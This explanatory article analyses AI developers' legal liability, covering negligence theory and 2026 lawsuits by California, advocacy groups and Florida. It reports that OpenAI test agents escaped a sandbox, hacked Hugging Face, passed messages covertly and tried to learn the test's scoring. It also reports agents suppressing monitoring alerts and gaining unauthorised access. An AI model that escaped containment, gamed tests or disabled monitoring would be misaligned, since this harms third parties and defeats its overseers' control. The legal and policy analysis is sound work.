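Under strict liability, the company's cheapest choice is the basic programme, because it will go bankrupt after a disaster whichever programme it chooses. Under negligence, the advanced programme becomes the cheapest because it protects the company from liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's point up to a limit. Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and avoids $800 million in expected harm. If jurors insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would do better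 to choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that no form of tort liability can deal adequately with harms this large.

Weil would address the problem by imposing punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a misaligned AI system running a drug trial harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000. Jurors find that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The victims would split that amount as punitive damages, so each would receive another $20 million. Existing law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so courts or legislatures would have to change it. Weil would also support compulsory insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, so that a developer would start paying for the risk when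 it released the model.

Weil's approach avoids the need to estimate P for ordinary accidents, but not for the catastrophes that matter most. If the chance in his example were 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil accepts that estimating that chance would be a formidable challenge, but argues that jurors would know more after an accident than a regulator could know before one. The developer's own risk assessments would be an obvious starting point for the jurors' estimate.

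## What are the first lawsuits doing with companies' safety statements?

Lawyers have begun quoting AI companies' safety statements against them, though the main cases so far aren't based on negligence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and four advocacy groups sued five leading developers in a single suit. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. No court was known to have ruled on either by early December, so the plaintiffs' claims about the companies' conduct are still allegations.

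### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, such as running software or using websites, could hack. The agents were built on experimental models and ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

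Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its own report. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI made its finding public on 21 July. It said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

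On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published reports on the attack. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when a model misbehaves, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

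### Did OpenAI have to report the attack under SB 53?

SB 53 probably didn't clearly require a report. Nobody is known to have been hurt or to have lost anything close to $1 billion, so the attack could be reportable only as an incident in which a model deceives its developer.

The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but a model can find a hole in a sandbox without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that a single attack with no injuries doesn't show the material increase in catastrophic risk that the definition requires.

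The definition also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI might argue that this exclusion applies because it was running a hacking test. That argument looks weaker, because a sandboxed hacking test doesn't test whether a model will deceive the people in charge of it.

The case for a duty to report would be much stronger if the agents disguised their traffic or hid the message board from OpenAI's monitors. The 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 4 August. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed anything, because the reports are confidential.

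A later discovery may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If they did so deceptively during ordinary work, the company could have disputed only the question of catastrophic risk.

### What are California's two claims?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

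Bonta's first claim is unfair competition. The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent". To show that a statement was "fraudulent", the state must prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

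The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or threatens a considerable number of people. A traditional example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. California courts have applied the claim more broadly. In 2017, in *People v. ConAgra*, an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous.

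That precedent helps Bonta because it depended on what the companies knew when they made their statements. But lead paint was in a great many homes and was poisoning children, whereas Bonta's case relies more on harm that might happen. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society.

Neither claim requires the state to prove negligence. Bonta nevertheless alleges in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Proving this would help him show that the testing was unreasonable, and would weaken the account of a "rogue" AI that nobody could have stopped,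 which he dismisses as science fiction.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it return any money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In 2022, a California appeals court counted individual communications and approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

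### Which of OpenAI's statements does the state use?

The table lists the main statements and documents that Bonta relies on. The last column gives the argument that each one supports.

| Statement or document | Timing | What it helps the state argue |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | For nearly a decade before the attack | OpenAI knew about this kind of danger |
| Assurances of robust monitoring and secure sandboxes | Before | The assurances were misleading |
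| Assurances of strict control and constant oversight during experimental tests | Before | The same |
| OpenAI's internal policies | Before | OpenAI broke its own rules |
| Its statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | After | Its monitoring had serious gaps |
| Its admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times | After | The attack was not an isolated failure |
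| Its report that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | October 2026 | The danger continues |
| Its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise | November 2026 | The danger will probably grow |

The warnings and the assurances are much more damaging together than apart. A company that warns about cyberattacks is only being frank, and if it wrongly believes its sandbox is secure, it may simply be mistaken. Bonta alleges that OpenAI understood the danger, told people it was under control, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

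The allegation that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during testing is less damaging than it sounds, because testers often need models without them. But the sandbox and monitoring then become the main protection for everyone else.

Vague wording may protect OpenAI less here than it would under SB 53. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is hard to break, but it can still mislead readers who take it to mean that dangerous models can't reach the internet. OpenAI could reply that the promise is too general to rely on. If OpenAI's wording was as strong as "constant oversight", that promise would be harder to defend after agents spent two and a half days attacking another company.

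### What do the 80 incidents show?

In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", using a count OpenAI had given his office. The incidents could range from serious break-ins to agents briefly reaching a website they shouldn't have.

The incidents described in the complaint include attacks on software code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

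The number matters most if many of the incidents happened before July, because a developer whose agents had already escaped 30 times could hardly call the next escape a surprise. If OpenAI found nearly all of the incidents afterwards, by searching old logs, they would be stronger evidence about the quality of its monitoring than about what it knew.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says that "far more is required" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office.

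Other companies' lawyers will notice that OpenAI's most quoted admission came from its answers to the state, and they may decide to answer more narrowly. But narrow answers are risky too, because the state has also used OpenAI's alleged silence against the company.

### Is the case about SB 53?

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a nuisance, but not SB 53. The Associated Press and CBS News accounts of the suit don't mention an SB 53 claim either. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also doesn't mention one, and describes the alleged violations as poor safety procedures, disregard for public safety, testing a dangerous product without oversight and misleading statements.

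SB 53 could still be relevant because California courts let the state use a violation of almost any other law to show that a business practice was "unlawful". The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could become an SB 53 argument if the policy in question was the official framework it had published in May.

If the state doesn't use SB 53, several things follow:

- OpenAI doesn't face the Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation in this case.
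- The court won't have to decide how detailed a framework must be, or whether OpenAI's voluntary policy binds it.
- Bonta doesn't have to show that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.
- A win for the state won't prove that OpenAI violated SB 53, and a loss won't prove that it complied.

Bonta had good reasons to rely on laws other than SB 53, though they may not have been the reasons he did so. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, but he wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI's framework is also full of qualified promises. SB 53 may be more useful in this case as a source of documents than as a cause of action, though the state could still ask to add a claim under it.

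The case had not got far by early December, and no formal answer from OpenAI was publicly known. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### "Every major AI lab" has this problem

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out one company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new system for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

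There is evidence that more than one developer has this problem. The advocacy groups' complaint describes incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Johnson, METR and others have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

This defence could backfire, though. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have known about it too. Courts can also find that a whole industry has been careless, as one did with the tugboats that had no radios. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the labs recognised the problem only after the attack, or if OpenAI can show that its containment was as good as anyone's and that no known method would have worked.

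### What could OpenAI have foreseen before July?

Much of the public evidence dates from after the attack. The August reports can help prove what the agents did in July, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time. The October and November findings have the same limit, as does the Midas Project's complaint about missing loss-of-control tiers, which Forlini reported in September.

Some older evidence comes from February, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex recorded the model deleting security alerts in an exercise. That same month, the Midas Project made its accusation about the model's safeguards, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process". The accusation concerned the risk from models that OpenAI used in-house, though the Midas Project didn't predict an attack on another company.

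The most important allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. According to IBTimes UK, the state says OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If staff ignored such signs, OpenAI knew about the danger, but if they missed them, the state would have to show that a reasonable developer would have noticed.

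Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News in August that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", which helps OpenAI because it comes from the victim. But the legal test is whether a developer could have anticipated the general kind of harm, and a hacking model escaping during a hacking test is not a remote possibility. The previously unknown flaw is also a limited excuse, because it explains how the agents got into Hugging Face but not how they got out of OpenAI's sandbox.

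The records that would settle the matter are mostly inside the company.

| Question | Evidence that would help the state | Evidence that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Had agents escaped before? | Alerts or staff messages dated before 11 July | Proof that it discovered earlier escapes only in its later review |
| Did OpenAI know the sandbox was weak? | An internal warning about the route the agents used | Attempts by skilled testers to break out, all of which failed |
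| Should monitoring have caught the attack? | Logs showing that staff could easily have read the 70,000 messages and files | Signs that the agents hid their messages in a new way |
| Would better containment have worked? | A cheap fix that engineers had proposed and managers had postponed | Tests showing that the agents could have defeated the fix |

OpenAI would take a risk by arguing that the agents hid their messages. The argument would make the attack look less foreseeable, but also more like the kind of deceptive incident that SB 53 requires companies to report.

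Courts usually bar the use of later repairs to prove carelessness, which weakens OpenAI's promise of "more isolated" test environments as evidence for the state. The promise would become useful mainly if OpenAI claimed that better isolation had been impossible.

### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that defended California's training-data law against xAI, is one of the legal teams. Scripps News described the case as an attempt to freeze the companies' models.

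Bonta focuses on what OpenAI promised. The groups focus on what the companies and their leaders have feared. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they cite:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%;
- Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence;
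- Elon Musk of SpaceX, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon";
- a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity";
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who acknowledged concerns about keeping control of superintelligence.

These statements are good evidence that the leaders took extreme risks seriously, but they do little to help a court assess any particular model. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and an estimated 25% chance that the future goes badly doesn't show whether a test in July 2026 had adequate monitoring. The recent incidents that the groups list, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, are more useful for that.

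The newest statement quoted in the lawsuits comes from a document filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, in which Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A lawsuit quoted the warning two days later. Under securities law, a company that wants to sell shares to the public is expected to describe its risks. Plaintiffs could use transparency reports under SB 53 in the same way, and companies can't avoid this by staying silent, because they have to publish the reports.

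The groups' biggest hurdle may be standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. None of the four groups is among the hacking victims named in the complaint.

They might still have standing under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources, other than on the lawsuit itself, responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission. A group that had to divert staff from other work after the July attack might meet that test, but it would still have to connect that spending to unlawful or unfair conduct by each company it sued. The Attorney General doesn't have to show any such loss, so his case is more likely to reach the stage where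 OpenAI must hand over internal records.

### Florida's negligence claims over ChatGPT

Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Associated Press reported in November that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

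A negligence claim is easier to make on these facts than over the July attack, because Florida can point to users who died or were injured, while nobody is known to have suffered physical harm at Hugging Face.

Florida also uses OpenAI's remarks about its safety testing. It alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o in one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business's *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as later admitting that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The quotation is good evidence of haste, but that team tests for catastrophic risks, so Florida would still have to show that a longer evaluation would have revealed the harm to ordinary users.

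The Florida Attorney General's Office says that its allegations about OpenAI's public statements are based on personal knowledge, and that all its other allegations are made on "information and belief". Published safety statements are attractive to plaintiffs because a lawyer can quote them accurately on the first day of a case, long before a judge orders the company to hand over its files.
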